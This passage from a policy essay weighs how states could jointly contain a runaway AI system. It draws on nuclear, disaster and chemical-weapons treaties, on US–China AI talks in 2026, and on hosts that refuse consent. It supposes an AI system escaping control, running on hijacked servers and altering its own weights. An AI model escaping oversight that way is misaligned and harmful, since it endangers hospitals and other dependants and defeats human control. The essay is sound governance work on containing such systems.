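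The 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage takes a different approach. It makes a nuclear plant's operator liable for an accident whether or not the operator was at fault, and requires the operator to carry insurance. An AI treaty could likewise make the developer or operator of the runaway system liable for damage from both the system and the shutdown. This would give companies a stronger reason to keep control of their systems. The rule would fail if nobody could identify the operator, or if the losses were larger than the company and its insurer could pay. Governments would then have to cover the rest, and many would probably resist, given how many reject the liability rules for nuclear assistance.

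The hospital would also need someone to bring its claim. When a company or aid organisation has a dispute with a state it helped, the Tampere Convention allows the claimant's home government to take up the claim. Under the same procedure, Kenya could take up the hospital's claim so that the hospital would not have to sue in an Irish court.

Compensation would arrive long after patients had needed their records. Members could reduce the harm by requiring large data centres to keep a list of the hospitals, emergency services and payment systems, at home and abroad, that depend on them. Even an hour's warning would let some of these users switch to a backup, and staff could reconnect the listed users first when service resumes.

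### Access to models and networks without giving away secrets

Both sides in a nuclear mission promise to protect confidential information. Such a promise is less reassuring when responders need access to an AI model, because anyone who copies its weights has the model itself. Responders may also find traces of a state's intelligence work on its networks. Tampere prohibits the host from using borrowed equipment for anything unrelated to the disaster. An AI mechanism would need a similar limit on how responders use the information they collect, although nobody could easily check that they had deleted it.

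Members could instead limit what responders see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure called managed access, under which a host can cover sensitive displays and log off computers while inspectors look for evidence of a violation. In an AI emergency, the developer could keep the weights on its own machines, run the tests responders asked for and show them the results. A network owner could hand over the times and addresses of connections but not the contents of messages.

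A dishonest developer could run the tests on a different model. Responders could guard against this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If the weights found on a hijacked server and the developer's weights give the same code, they are almost certainly identical, and neither side has had to show its file to the other. The check works only for exact copies, so if the system had changed its own weights even slightly, responders would have to compare behaviour instead.

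### Why rivals share satellite images

The United States, China and Russia belong to some of the same emergency mechanisms, but their membership differs sharply from one to the next.

| Mechanism | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear assistance convention | Party | Party | Party |
| Space Charter | Two member agencies | Member agency | Member agency |
| International Energy Agency | Member | Associate since 2015 | Neither |
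| Tampere Convention | Signed, never ratified | Never signed | Signed, never ratified |

As an associate, China takes part in some of the IEA's work but has no vote on oil releases and no duty to join them. This is partly because only OECD countries can become full members, and China is not one. Its lack of full membership is therefore weaker evidence about rivalry than it first appears. Even without that rule, China would find the IEA harder to join than the Charter.

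After a flood, a space agency can choose which satellite to offer without revealing what its country's spy satellites can do. An IEA member has to report its oil stocks, which the IEA publishes every month, while China releases no regular figures for its strategic reserve. Satellite maps usually help a third country, such as Afghanistan after an earthquake, but an oil release also helps a rival that keeps its own stocks full.

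The Charter's structure also helps rivals cooperate. Since 2011, US law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval, but the Charter's American members are two other agencies, and they cooperate through a group. Members promise only their best efforts, so none has to depend on a rival or take orders from one.

China cut its oil imports in 2026, which eased the shortage for other countries even though China had not promised them any help. A rival outside a mechanism can therefore help by acting in parallel, but the mechanism's members can't plan on that help.

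For AI, willingness to share would probably depend on what the sender had to reveal.

| What one rival gives the other | What it reveals | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that a machine is infected, such as file hashes and network addresses | Little | Both |
| Warning that a model is out of control | An embarrassing failure | The country warned |
| Clean-up tool | Weaknesses that the sender knows how to find | Both |
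| Server records | Customers, and perhaps intelligence work | The investigators |
| Model weights | Much of the developer's technical lead | The rival |

Signs of infection are most like satellite images, so they are the natural thing to share first. Sharing a clean-up tool is riskier because the receiver could study it to find new ways into other people's computers. Handing over model weights would require more trust than cooperation on oil spills or satellite images ever has, and managed access might be the only arrangement rivals could accept.

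### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China discussed keeping the most powerful AI models away from criminals and other non-state groups (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

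At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create the incident channel the United States had proposed, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the American one uses "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

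On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should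 begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The two governments accept the principle of human control and the value of a warning, but neither has promised to disconnect a server, send a specialist or accept one from the other. Bessent also described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Beijing could easily see an American request to cut off servers rented by Chinese customers as another chip restriction.

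According to EconoTimes, Bessent described the planned channel as a way for each side to warn of serious incidents involving its own models. But anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models and run them anywhere, so other governments may discover that a copy is causing harm before the country that built the model does. The duty to warn would work better if it fell on whichever government discovered the incident.

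The interests of China and the United States overlap most when neither is to blame, as when criminals misuse a model or nobody knows who started a runaway system. A first joint procedure could cover only those cases. The two governments also need to agree on how to rate the severity of an incident. China has official guidelines that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Comparing these guidelines with American practice would be a useful task for the dialogue and would reveal almost nothing about either side's models.

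### Starting with a small group

The case for a small group rests partly on speed. The space Charter needed two signatures to take effect and the nuclear convention needed three consents, while the Tampere Convention needed thirty, which took six and a half years. Allies also recognise each other's security clearances, have police who already work together, and worry less that a helper is a spy. They could agree on legal powers and run a serious exercise before a global conference had settled on definitions.

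A counterargument is that containment is only as effective as its weakest participant, so it fails without the states that host most of the machines. The United States has by far the largest share of the world's AI computing power, and China has the second largest. By this measure, an agreement between those two countries alone would achieve more than a treaty among all the others, but it would also have the least trust behind it.

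Containment needs every major power, but analysis, clean-up tools and exercises don't, so there is still a case for starting small. A small group could do that work first and offer its alerts and tools to non-members, as the space Charter offers its maps. It could also invite a non-member to join a single response without joining the treaty, for example by shutting down certain servers at an agreed hour.

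The founders of an AI mechanism would have to keep it from becoming a permanent bloc. The IEA admits only OECD members, a rule that made sense in 1974 but now excludes one of the world's largest oil consumers. An AI mechanism could avoid this by basing membership on what a state can contribute, such as a tested legal power to disconnect data centres.

### When the host refuses

None of the existing emergency mechanisms can stop a dangerous AI system on a state's territory if that state refuses consent. The nuclear and Tampere conventions, the WHO's outbreak network and the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve all depend on consent. Space agencies can photograph a country without its permission, but they cannot physically intervene there. Under the oil treaty, a response can start despite one member's objection, but it still relies on that member to deliver its own oil.

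Arms control offers a closer precedent. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the United States, China and Russia, have agreed in advance not to refuse a challenge inspection, which any member can request at short notice. The treaty's executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how a major power would react. Inspectors also have no power to destroy what they find, and if a government kept them out, they could only report it. Similar advance consent in an AI agreement would make refusal a breach, which would make penalties easier to justify, but it would not by itself get a server switched off.

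Other members could still act from outside the host country by blocking traffic from the affected servers, stopping chip sales to the host or threatening its trade. If a foreign cloud company owned the servers, its home government could order it to suspend them remotely. The host might forbid the company to comply, in which case the company would have to break one country's law.

International law gives states few grounds for acting without the host state's consent, such as by hacking into the servers or attacking the data centre. A state can plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The plea fails if the action would seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, as cutting power to a data centre that hospitals rely on might. It also fails if the state making it contributed to the danger, which a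 government might have done by neglecting to supervise the developer. Necessity cannot excuse the illegal use of force, and an accident with an AI system would hardly count as the armed attack that permits self-defence.

The host might also mistake a secret clean-up for the start of a war. A warning through the planned US–China channel could reduce that danger, but it would also give the host time to block the operation. Attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could lead to a worse disaster than the one the attack was meant to stop. Powerful states would therefore be tempted to use force only against weak ones, which would give weak states reason to stay out of any treaty that authorised it.

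A mechanism has a better chance of preventing a refusal than of overcoming one. A reluctant host is more likely to agree if its own engineers do the work, other members pay for it, foreigners see only the records they need, and the request does not imply wrongdoing.
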